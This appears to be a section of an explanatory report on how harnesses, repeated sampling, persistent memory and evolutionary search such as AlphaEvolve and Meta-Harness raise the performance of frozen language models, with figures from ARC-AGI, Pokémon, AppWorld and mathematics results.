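Land's harness relies on a variety of candidate answers, collecting up to 29, some from text, some from pictures of the grids and some from programs. GPT-5.2 produces 21 of them, and Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 produce the rest, so the harness's results aren't quite comparable with those of GPT-5.2 alone. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then act as judges, each reading all the candidates with their reasoning and choosing two answers. If the first 8 candidates largely agree, the harness skips the other 21 to save money.

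The cost of $38.99 is probably inflated. In Land's own run on the public puzzles, the harness scored 76.1% at $19.69 per puzzle, even though 84% of the requests to GPT-5.2 failed because of rate limits and server errors. Land suspects that similar failures roughly doubled the cost of the official run.

Unlike Greenblatt, Land found that repeated refinement made results worse, because the candidates became too similar. The two findings may be compatible. Greenblatt started with thousands of independent programs and revised only a few, and GPT-4o often made small coding mistakes that revision could fix. A newer model that has inferred the wrong rule probably gains less from revising its answer.

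The table also shows how quickly a better model can replace a harness. GPT-5.2 without a harness scored within about a point of Gemini 3 Pro running in Poetiq's harness, at a sixteenth of the cost. Poetiq then ran GPT-5.2 in its harness and reported 75%, but The Decoder notes that this wasn't an official semi-private result.

### Finding the right answer among many

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how repeated sampling affects coverage, which is the same as pass@k, on maths and coding tasks. In a simple harness, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% of a set of SWE-bench tasks with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

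Coverage c often followed a simple curve in the number of attempts k:

c ≈ exp(a × k^b)

Fitting the curve to the two scores above gives a ≈ −1.84 and b ≈ −0.21. For five attempts it predicts 27%, compared with the 29.6% Brown and colleagues measured. For 1,000 attempts it predicts about 65%, so quadrupling the largest budget would add only about 9 points.

Five attempts with DeepSeek's model cost $10.80 for the whole set, while a single attempt with GPT-4o cost $39 and solved 24%. But the 56% depends on tests to identify the right attempt, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

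Without such tests, most of the benefit disappears. On a set of hard maths problems, a small Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. When Brown and colleagues tried to pick the right answer by majority vote or with a separate model trained to score answers, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

Majority voting helps only when the right answer is already the model's most common one. If a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, more attempts make the vote more likely to pick the wrong answer. The most common answer is usually clear by about 100 attempts.

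ARC-AGI is in between, because the examples rule out many wrong programs but not all. On the public puzzles, at least one of Land's candidates was right for 144 of 167 grids, and the harness got 128 right. The judges recovered seven answers that a majority vote would have missed. In one case, 12 candidates agreed on one wrong answer and 8 on another, but the judges still picked the only correct candidate. But on the puzzle with the walls, the judges discarded the few candidates that had handled the walls correctly.

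### The exchange rate with training

*Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimates that, as a rough rule, a developer can train a model with a tenth of the compute and get the same performance by using 10 to 100 times as much compute on each task. For repeated sampling with a filter, the estimate is about 30 times as much (1.5 orders of magnitude).

Poetiq's harness gives a rough idea of what this means. It raised the cost per puzzle by a factor of 38, or about 1.6 orders of magnitude. If cost tracks compute and the rate for repeated sampling applies, the harness was worth

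10^(1.6/1.5) ≈ 12

times the training compute. The full range of 10 to 100 gives anything from 6 to 38. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests counting each order of magnitude at the time of use as 0.7 of one in training, which gives about 13. None of these rates comes from ARC-AGI, so they show only the likely scale. Ruiloba Portilla's later estimate for science questions, 25 times the inference for a tenth of the training, also falls within the range.

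Whether the trade saves compute overall depends on how many tasks the model has to do. Suppose an answer normally takes 10¹⁵ FLOP, and a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 10²⁵ needs 30 times as much per answer. Training takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP less, but each answer takes an extra 2.9 × 10¹⁶, so total compute is lower until the model has given about 300 million answers. The trade therefore suits somebody with a few thousand important problems much better than the developer of a popular chatbot.

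Compute spent during use can replace training compute only up to a point. According to *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation that uses the same estimates, most single techniques can shift no more than one or two orders of magnitude of compute between training and use. Villalobos and Atkinson thought that combining techniques could shift two or three. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that performs like one trained with 10²⁷ after a 10,000-fold increase in compute per task, but adds that many current methods level off well before that. Getting past that plateau takes new research as well as more compute.

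Scores on ARC-AGI also typically plateau when a model gets more time to reason, according to the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. Ord points to a chart on which OpenAI's reasoning models kept improving over a 10,000-fold range of compute, but the chart compares several models, so better training accounts for some of the rise.

### Harnesses that models improve themselves

People designed the harnesses above, partly by studying failures on practice puzzles. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) tested whether models could do this work, and whether the improvements would carry over to tasks they hadn't practised on. The tests used ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of the benchmark, in which an agent plays small games on a 64-by-64 grid without being told the rules or the goal.

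The score compares the agent with people playing for the first time. According to *VISTA* (2026), a paper on one of the harnesses for these games, a finished level earns full credit if the agent uses as many actions as the human baseline, and less if it uses more. An unfinished level earns nothing, and later levels count for more.

Each model started with a nearly empty project and used a fixed coding agent to build a harness. The harness played five development games, then the model read the records and scores and revised the code, and this cycle was repeated once. Lehmann and Vahdati tested nine combinations of model and reasoning effort three times each, which produced 27 harnesses with three versions each. They ran every version on the five development games and on 20 held-out games that the models got no feedback from, for a total of 2,025 evaluations.

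The first versions scored about the same on both sets, 26.1 on the development games and 24.5 on the held-out ones. Two revisions added 8.42 points on the development games but only 2.80 on the held-out games, so about two-thirds of the apparent improvement didn't carry over. The 95% interval for the held-out gain runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the true average gain could be zero or large enough to be useful. The interval for the difference between the two gains runs from 1.78 to 9.77, which excludes zero.

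Nine harnesses gained more than 5 points on the held-out games and three lost more than 5. With GPT-5.6 Sol, one revision improved how the harness handled memory and its budget of actions, and the score rose from 29 to 54. Two other revisions together cut the cost per game from $31 to $7, but the score fell from 44 to 22. Some of this variation is noise, since the scores from ten runs of one unchanged harness had a standard deviation of about 4 points.

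The models also changed the code too readily. They could have kept the existing code, but all 54 revisions added or removed at least 84 lines. If Lehmann and Vahdati had kept whichever version scored best on the development games, the held-out gain would have been 4.53 points, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68. They came up with this rule after seeing the results, so it still needs a new test.

Harnesses developed with human guidance score far higher, but those scores come from the 25 public games, which developers could study. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 38.3 on these games in a simple harness and 100 in the best human-guided one, with the same weights. Claude Opus 5 also reaches 100 with human guidance, while the harnesses it built and revised itself averaged about 40 on the held-out games. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) warns that near-perfect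 scores show only that models have mastered the public set, and that newer models may have seen the games in training.

Here too, the harness helps less when the model is stronger. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 in a simple harness that preserves its reasoning between moves, and between 92.6 and 97.6 in the harnesses it built for itself.

Adapting to a game while playing it seems to work better than preparing on other games. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports clear benefits on ARC-AGI-3 when an agent updates its memory, and in one version also its tools and skills, during the game. The agent's improvements then don't have to transfer to a game with different rules.

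## Agents that keep notes from one task to the next

An agent loses what it works out during an ARC-AGI-3 game when the game ends, unless the harness saves it. Persistent memory is text or code that a harness stores outside the model and makes available on later tasks. In the studies that introduced two of the best-known memory systems, saved notes mostly raised average scores by 3 to 17 percentage points with frozen weights. Later studies found that the gains often shrink or vanish as a model keeps rewriting its notes.

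### The cycle

After the agent attempts a task, the model reads the record of the attempt and writes down a lesson or saves a program that worked. The harness stores this with a short description. On a later task, the harness searches the store for matching entries, much as a retrieval program searches documents, and adds them to the prompt. Afterwards the model may revise or delete an entry. In the date bug example, the agent could note that the invoice code depends on the date format. An agent changing that format a month later could then find the note and run the invoice tests.

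*Memento-Skills* (2026) gives a formula for how behavior can change while the weights don't:

π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) × p(a | s, c)

The left side is the chance that the agent takes action a in situation s with the store M. The sum runs over the stored entries c. For each entry, μ is the chance that the harness retrieves it, and p is the chance that the frozen model takes action a after reading it. Suppose the harness finds the invoice note 80% of the time, and the model then runs the invoice tests 90% of the time. When the harness retrieves an irrelevant note instead, the model runs the tests 30% of the time. The chance that the agent runs the tests is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. If the store fills up with similar notes and the harness finds the right one only half the time, that chance drops to 0.60.

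### Voyager's library of programs

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind for Minecraft. GPT-4 proposed a goal, wrote a program to achieve it, and corrected the program using error messages from the game. Once a separate GPT-4 call judged that the program had worked, the harness saved it. For each new goal, the harness retrieved the five saved programs with the most relevant descriptions, so new programs could build on old ones.

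In the headline result, Voyager made wooden tools 15.3 times faster than AutoGPT, a general agent program, taking 6 rounds of prompting instead of 92. But Voyager without its library took only 7 rounds, so nearly all of that speed advantage came from the rest of the harness. The library helped more with harder goals. Iron tools took 21 rounds with it and 29 without, and only the full version made a diamond tool, in one run out of three.

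The library also worked in a new Minecraft world. Voyager took 18 to 21 rounds to reach each of four unfamiliar goals with the library, and 26 to 36 without it. AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts at these goals on its own, but succeeded in 4 of 12 when it had Voyager's library.

### Continual Harness

In 2025 a Gemini model finished several Pokémon games while people watched it play and improved its harness. Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Harness*, automated the people's part of this work. Their system runs as follows:

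1. The model receives a screenshot, a text map of the visible area and the titles of its stored notes. It then presses buttons or runs a saved program.
2. At regular intervals, the harness gives the recent record to a Refiner, which is another call to the same model. The Refiner looks for problems such as walking in circles, failed tool calls and stalled goals.
3. The Refiner rewrites the agent's instructions. It also adds, edits or deletes skills (mostly programs), memories (facts about the game) and sub-agents (separate prompts for jobs such as battles).
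4. The game continues from the same point with the new harness.

Karten and colleagues compared this with a minimal harness that had the same screen, map and buttons but no notes. These are median results for reaching 31 milestones in Pokémon Emerald:

| Base model | Minimal harness | Continual Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% for $215 | 100% for $130 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77% for $30 | 80% for $42, starting with an earlier run's notes |
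| Gemini 3 Flash-Lite | 20% for $11 | 3% to 13% for a similar cost or more |

Extra compute cannot explain the gain with the strongest model, because the cost fell by 40%. A better first prompt cannot explain it either, because both versions started from the same basic interface. With the weakest model, the notes made the results worse.

Most of the benefit came from saved programs for finding routes. At first their routes were nearly 50% worse than the best possible one, but repairs soon reduced this to less than 10%. The model never ran most of the programs it wrote, and it rarely reread its facts unless it had inherited them from an earlier run. It is less clear whether inheriting notes helps overall. For Pokémon Red, runs with inherited notes beat fresh runs at every milestone according to the paper's main text, but fell behind them according to its appendix, after the model replaced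 inherited sub-agents with new ones that it hadn't yet debugged.

In a later post, also titled *Continual Harness*, Karten tested the system on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. It scored 20.5% for $774, compared with 8.3% for $5,674 when the same model ran in Hermes Agent. Saved programs produced 62% of its actions, whereas the model in Hermes Agent kept writing similar scripts from scratch. Different stopping rules explain part of the cost difference. Continual Harness stopped a game once a level took five times as many actions as a person needs, while Hermes Agent could continue for 10,000 actions and finished slightly more levels, 70 against 64. Newer models score far higher on these games in simple harnesses.

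### Separating experience from prompts and compute

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) stores lessons in a "playbook", a list of short entries. The model attempts a task in one call, extracts lessons from the record of that attempt in a second, and turns them into new entries in a third. Ordinary code then merges these into the list, so the model never rewrites the whole playbook. Each entry has counters for how often the model found it helpful or harmful.

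They tested the method, ACE for short, on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email. The base model was DeepSeek-V3.1:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No notes | 42.4 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | 46.0 |
| GEPA, a program that searches for a better prompt | 46.4 |
| ACE playbook from training tasks, fixed before the test | 59.4 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier system that takes notes during the test | 51.9 |
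| ACE during the test, starting empty | 56.1 |
| ACE during the test, starting with a playbook | 59.5 |

A playbook that stays fixed during the test is in effect a better first prompt, and it added 17 points. When the playbook started empty, experience gathered during the test added 13.7 points. Combining the two added 17.1 points, barely more than the fixed playbook alone, so they seem to contain much the same lessons.

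*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of notes from the effect of compute. After each task, a model judges whether the attempt succeeded, without seeing the right answer, and writes a few general strategies or warnings. The harness adds these notes to the store and never edits them. On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, the notes raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 46.7% to 53.9%. Storing raw records of past attempts gave Flash only 42.1%, and storing routines from successful attempts gave it 44.1%.

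Flash with notes therefore beat Pro without them. Davidson and colleagues used results like this to estimate compute-equivalent gains, but Google hasn't published the training compute of either model, so no such estimate is possible here.

For the shopping tasks, Ouyang and colleagues also varied the number of attempts and had the harness pick the best one:

| | One attempt | Best of five |
|---|---|---|
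| Without notes | 39.0% | 42.2% |
| With notes | 49.7% | 55.1% |

Notes raised the score for a single attempt by 10.7 points, while four more attempts without notes raised it by only 3.2. Judging attempts and writing notes takes some compute, but probably much less than four extra attempts. The notes also shortened the average attempt from 8.2 steps to 6.1. Lessons from failures accounted for part of the gain, since notes from successful attempts alone gave a score of 46.5%.

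Both systems depend on feedback. The judge in ReasoningBank was right only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks, but simulated judges with accuracies from 70% to 90% gave similar results. ACE was less robust on a financial labelling task, where accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3% when it took notes during the test without access to the right answers.

### What happens as notes accumulate

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that performance often rises, peaks and then falls. In one test, a coding agent had full control of its notes while working through a stream of puzzles like those in ARC-AGI:

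| Base model | No notes | Peak | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 19 puzzles it had already solved without notes. The model updated its notes after each puzzle, with access to the correct solutions, and after ten rounds it could solve only 10 of the 19. The size of this drop is misleading because they chose the puzzles knowing the model had solved them. In a fairer test with 33 puzzles and ten runs, the average score fell from 58.5% without notes to 38.5% after ten rounds of updates. With those notes, the model failed 13 of the 33 puzzles in all ten runs.

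They then changed how the model could update its notes:

| Update method | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only add notes | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but never edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add notes, without seeing earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no notes | 76.6% |

Each time an agent rewrites its notes, it loses detail and carries old mistakes into the new version. Zhang, Hu and colleagues saw an extreme case in Dynamic Cheatsheet, where the model rewrites all its notes at once. A single update shrank the notes from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy dropped from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model scored with no notes.

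ACE was designed to prevent this, but it did less well when other researchers tested it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues ran it on AppWorld with four models, without access to correct answers. One model's score rose by 6 points, and the other three scored the same as without notes or 1 point lower. Raw records aren't a permanent solution either, because they eventually outgrow the context window.

### Wrong lessons that persist

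A wrong rule can return after the note containing it is deleted. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent acts on a bad rule, the harness stores a record of those actions, and the model later derives the same rule from the record. The evidence for this loop is a correlation between old and new notes, which doesn't prove that the old notes caused the new ones.

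As a remedy, they tested a harness that keeps the raw records, has the model write fresh advice for a task when that seems useful, and discards the advice afterwards. Over three models and three benchmarks, this averaged 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for raw records alone, 49.0% for stored lessons and about 41% for a simple agent with no memory. But when the same harness saved its advice for later tasks, Llama-4-Scout's success rate on a set of household tasks dropped from 54.7% to 26.7%.

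One of the human-supervised Pokémon runs shows how long a bad note can mislead a model. The model wanted to fly to the Power Plant, which that game doesn't allow. It wrote a menu program and saved a note telling itself to trust the program's output. But it called the program in the wrong format, so the program never ran and the harness only moved the cursor down. The model took this as a sign that everything was working and sent the same request 842 times. It gave up after 1,003 turns, when the cursor had gone through every city and returned to the start.

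Some notes are correct but come up in the wrong situation. In the household tasks, lessons about putting an object somewhere misled agents that had to clean the object first. In a simulated shop, one stored routine led the agent to keep clicking through pages of results instead of buying anything, and deleting the routine raised the success rate.

Newer systems try to catch such errors. *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) has the model revise the notes it has just used, based on the result, and *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) accepts a change only after checking that earlier successes still hold. Karten's ARC-AGI-3 version rates each memory from 1 (an untested guess) to 5 (repeatedly confirmed).

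### Notes written by another model

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) had two models read each other's notes on 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank. Mistral Large solved 6.4% of the tasks per attempt without notes, 17.0% on average while building up its own notes, and 28.9% with notes written by Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Sonnet 5, the stronger model, also improved, from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's notes.

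These gains came from tasks that the note-writing model had already seen. It had received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, and the other model then faced the same 97 tasks, though with varied conversations. When the models were building their own notes, their first attempts were about as successful overall as attempts without notes, even though lessons from other tasks were accumulating during that round. The experiment therefore shows that one model can use another's record of a solution, but it does not show that general skill carries over. Tablan and colleagues also work for the company that makes the memory system, and they ran each condition only once. They cite an earlier study, MemCollab, in which another model's notes could make a model perform worse than it did with no notes, because the notes also contained the first model's habits.

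### Improvement stored outside the weights

Compute spent on extra attempts at a task helps only with that task, while a useful note also helps with later ones. Copying the note to a thousand other agents takes almost no compute, and it can remain useful after the base model is replaced. *Prime Agent* (2026) stores facts, instructions, programs and sub-agents as separate entries that later sessions can use, and it saves earlier versions so that the agent can undo a bad change.

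People can read these entries, which makes them easier to inspect than weights. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that an operator could delete private or outdated information directly. But deleting a note leaves the records that the agent produced while following it, and the agent can relearn the lesson from them. An inspector who compared only the weights would see no change, even after months of improvement. A thief would have to steal the store to get any of that improvement, and could then try it with a different model.

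## AlphaEvolve's search for better programs

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, keeps improving its answer to a single task by storing earlier programs and their scores. Each time the harness asks a frozen model for a new version, it shows the model some of these programs and scores. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices in fewer steps than what had been the best known method for 56 years. It also sped up part of the training of Google's Gemini models.

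### The loop

The user supplies a first program, which can be very crude, and an evaluator, a piece of code that scores any new version. If the task is to find the largest network with some property, the evaluator runs the program to build a network, checks the property and returns the network's size. The harness then repeats five steps:

1. It picks one program from the store as the parent, and a few others as inspiration.
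2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and any background the user has provided, such as equations or research papers.
3. The model outputs edits, each consisting of a piece of the parent's code and its replacement.
4. The harness applies the edits, and the evaluator runs and scores the new program.
5. The new program goes into the store, where it can become a parent later.

If the harness always picked the highest scorer, the store would soon fill with near-copies of one idea. AlphaEvolve's selection borrows from two older methods that prevent this. One sorts programs into bins by their features and keeps the best in each bin, so an unusual program can be kept despite a mediocre score. The other divides programs into "islands" that develop separately and occasionally exchange programs. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) uses three islands and ten bins per feature in its tests of OpenEvolve,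 an open-source version of the system.

Gemini 2.0 Flash and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro wrote the edits. Flash produced many ideas quickly, and Pro occasionally added better ones. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve's search happens entirely at inference time. Some related systems, such as TTT-Discover, instead adapt the model's weights to the problem during the search.

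AlphaEvolve's forerunner was FunSearch, a 2023 system that Google DeepMind (2025) describes as the first demonstration that language models could help discover provably correct results on an open scientific problem. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, needed millions of samples from a small model, and did no better with a larger one. AlphaEvolve can edit hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of samples, and benefits from stronger models.

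### What it found

The usual way to multiply two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for the 4×4 case. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Other methods with fewer than 49 exist, but they don't work on larger matrices. The 2% reduction from 49 to 48 compounds for larger matrices, because each can be treated as a 4×4 grid of smaller ones. For 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, AlphaEvolve's method takes (48/49)⁶ ≈ 0.88 times as many multiplications as Strassen's, or about 12% fewer.

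The model edited a search program, and that program found the 48-multiplication method. The program starts from random numbers and adjusts them until they describe a correct method. The evaluator ran each version from several random starts and recorded the fewest multiplications any run reached. It also rounded the numbers to whole or half values to make sure the method was exact. The search program uses gradients, as training does, but the numbers it adjusts aren't the weights of a language model.

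These are some of the main results:

| Task | Previous best | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying 4×4 complex matrices | 49 multiplications | 48 |
| Multiplying a 4×5 by a 5×6 matrix | 93 multiplications | 90 |
| Spheres that can touch a central one of the same size, in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
| Matrix-multiplication code for training Gemini | experts' version | 23% faster |
| Attention code for running a transformer | already optimised version | 32% faster |
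| Assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres | rule already in use | recovers 0.7% of all computing resources |

Novikov and colleagues also applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Some improvements were tiny. On a problem posed by Paul Erdős, the bound changed only in the sixth decimal place.

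The data-centre rule is short enough to check by hand. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and m the share of its free memory. Each machine's score is

−(c + m + c/m + m/c)

and the highest score has priority. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 8 gigabytes free scores −3, because c and m are both 0.5. A machine with 4 processors and 40 gigabytes free scores −5.8. The rule prefers the first machine, where the job uses both resources in proportion. On the second, the processors would run out while most of the memory was still free, and no other job could use it.

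A new mathematical record can be checked directly against the old one, but a rule for future jobs could fit past jobs too closely. The team therefore tested its rule on recent workloads that the search hadn't used, then measured the effect across Google's machines. They also split the data for the Gemini code in half, using one half for the search and the other for testing. These gains therefore carried over to new cases, unlike much of the improvement in the self-built ARC-AGI-3 harnesses.

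### Separating the model, the evaluator and the trials

Novikov and colleagues tested five changes to the system on the matrix problem, one at a time, and repeated two of them on the sphere problem. In one test, they removed evolution by giving the model the same first program every time, which reduced the search to repeated sampling. In the others, they left out the background information, used only a single small model, switched off the automatic rewriting of prompts, or allowed edits to only one function instead of the whole file. Every change made the results clearly worse over the same compute budget. They published curves averaged over three runs but no figure for each part's contribution, and they tested the small model only on the matrix problem.

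Evolution helps because it keeps partial successes. The winning matrix search took 15 mutations. Suppose each useful change turns up once in 100 attempts. Finding all 15 one after another would take about 1,500 attempts, whereas a single attempt would have a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of containing them all. This exaggerates the advantage, since one edit can contain several good ideas. But it shows how a frozen model can arrive at a program it would practically never write in a single attempt, which matters for whether such results count as new ability.

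The arithmetic also depends on each step raising the score. If every program scores zero until one is perfect, the scores give no basis for choosing between the imperfect ones. Much of the human effort therefore goes into the evaluator. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the kinds of reward that guided it towards valid solutions. Outside mathematicians also suggested most of the problems on which the system set new records, and advised on how to formulate them.

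It is less clear how much the details of the evolutionary method matter. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that uses models with public weights. The system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, so the gains don't depend on Google's models. It also beat two other open-source systems on 6 of the 9 under matched conditions, which suggests design makes some difference. However, *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) challenges the whole approach. The "no evolution" test can't settle this, because a simple method could still work better than sending the same program to the model thousands of times.

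Counting model calls also leaves out much of the compute. Evaluating one candidate can take around 100 compute-hours, so evaluating 1,000 candidates at that rate would take 100,000 compute-hours, in addition to the compute used by the model.

### Why the answers need automatic scores

Thousands of candidates are too many for people to grade, and most are no improvement. The automatic evaluator lets the system discard wrong suggestions without anyone reading them, and a false idea can't spread through the store if it lowers the score. Novikov and colleagues accept that relying on this evaluator rules out tasks that need experiments by hand. A model can grade qualities that are hard to define in code, such as simplicity, but they use these grades only to supplement the automatic score.

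Even an automatic score can be a poor measure of the real goal. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a run that tested about 2,500 designs for probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal values. In the final tests, the designs it found improved on the starting design by less than their search scores had suggested. Preparing the task so that the search worked also took a lot of effort. The method is therefore poorly suited to business plans or historical arguments, however good the model is, unless somebody can write a program that reliably recognises a better one.

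### Results from a single prompt

By 2026, stronger models could solve open problems without an evolutionary harness. In August, OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had solved ten major problems. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that solving all ten took roughly $2,000 worth of tokens.

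OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* followed on October 6 with a far larger set of results from an unreleased model. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 372 problems with solutions or partial results in *On mass-produced math*, out of about 4,000 given to the model. The model fully solved 63% of the 372, and 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs.

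This is good evidence that a strong base model can succeed with less search. FunSearch needed millions of samples and AlphaEvolve thousands, while most of these results needed one prompt. The problems were also less restricted. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which AlphaEvolve's method is suited to finding. Most of the others were general proofs, for which it is hard to write an evaluator that rewards partial progress.

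But one prompt can use a lot of compute. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. If AlphaEvolve's model wrote 2,000 candidate programs of 5,000 tokens each, it would produce 10 million tokens, which is within that range. ChatGPT Pro's model may try and reject ideas in its own reasoning that AlphaEvolve would have tried as separate programs. In that case, training has moved part of the search from the harness into the model, much as it did with chain of thought.

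Leech and colleagues estimate that a result costs very roughly $100 to $1,000. If each unsuccessful attempt cost as much, including those attempts raises the average cost of the 372 results to between about $1,100 and $11,000 each.

OpenAI disclosed little about how its model produced the proofs. It published the prompts for only ten of them, and Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, objects that outsiders can't tell whether the model wrote each proof in one go or through a repeated process. Harder problems seem to need more search. OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, took 10,000 agents and millions of dollars in computing, according to the Scientific American report in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Nobody has published a test that runs the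 newer model with and without an evolutionary harness on the same problems, so it is unknown how much the harness still helps.

### Code that makes training cheaper

AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini shows how a gain with frozen weights can feed back into training. Gemini's training uses a kernel, a small program that performs one common operation on a chip, to multiply matrices. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for dividing large matrices into pieces, which made the kernel 23% faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. The work took days instead of the several months engineers had needed.

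Together, the two percentages imply that the kernel accounted for about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. A 1% saving is like having 1.01 times the compute, and about 230 such savings would have to compound to reach a factor of ten. Still, unlike the gain from repeated attempts, this one doesn't require extra compute for every answer, and Google can keep it for later models that use the same kernel.

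The new rule changes how the chip divides up the work without changing the number of operations. Google therefore saves time and money but can't fit a larger training run under a limit counted in FLOP. A training method that reached the same ability with fewer operations would weaken the limit. AlphaEvolve's loop can search for such a method because the evaluator is allowed to train a small model and return its test score. Other researchers have used similar loops to rewrite the agent itself.

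## Automated redesign of prompts and agent code

AlphaEvolve's loop rewrites the answer to one problem. Harness search uses a similar loop to rewrite the harness, to make a frozen model better at a class of tasks, including ones it hasn't attempted. Scores on the tasks used in the search often rise a lot. But when researchers analyzed 21 such gains, they traced on average about two-thirds of the gain to shortcuts that fit one benchmark and to extra compute per task.

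### The problem a search tries to solve

*Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) states the goal formally for a fixed model M and a harness H:

maximise J(M, H) over H, where J(M, H) = E[r(τ, x)]

Here x is a task drawn at random from the kind the user cares about, τ is the full record of one attempt at x by M inside H, and r is the score for that attempt. E is the average over these tasks and attempts.

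Nobody can calculate this average, because it covers tasks nobody has written down yet. A search instead has to use the average score on a search set, which often has fewer than 100 tasks. A harness can raise that score without raising J if it contains something that helps only on those tasks.

The harness a search picks can also just be lucky. Suppose a search tests 40 equally good harnesses, and chance moves each score by about 2 points (one standard deviation). The search will pick the harness with the highest score, and that score will on average be 4.3 points too high.

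### The Meta-Harness loop

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, had one AI agent redesign the harness of another model. The redesigning agent, or proposer, was Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6. The loop works like this:

1. The program runs a few starting harnesses on the search set. For each one, it saves the code, the scores and the traces, which are full records of prompts, tool calls and outputs.
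2. The proposer searches these files for the reasons attempts failed.
3. It writes a few new harnesses, each a single Python file.
4. The program checks that the new harnesses run, scores them on the search set and saves the results with the others.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, the harnesses that did best on the search set go on to a final test.

A typical run takes a few hours and tests about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds. AlphaEvolve uses a rule to choose which earlier program to build on, but here the proposer chooses which files to read. In one run, it read a median of 82 files per round.

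The traces mattered most. On a text classification task, the best harness reached 56.7% on the search set when the proposer could read the traces, 41.3% when it had only code and scores, and 38.7% when it had code, scores and written summaries of the traces.

The proposer used this history in a search on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Its first two harnesses each combined a bug fix with the same new prompt about cleaning up, and scores fell by 5.6 and 6.7 points. The proposer concluded that the prompt had caused both drops by leading the agent to delete files it still needed. Without that prompt, the loss shrank to 1.1 points. Three more changes to the control code also failed. In round seven, the proposer left the existing code alone and added one command, which runs before the first model call and lists the working folder, the installed programming languages and the available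 memory. This produced the best harness so far, because the model no longer had to use its first few turns to find this out.

The final harnesses beat strong alternatives, though often by small margins. On new items from three classification datasets, the chosen harness averaged 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for ACE, the playbook system. Most of that lead came from one dataset about criminal charges. On olympiad-level maths problems, a harness that looks up similar solved problems raised the average score of five models by 4.7 points, but an ordinary keyword search raised it by 3.4.

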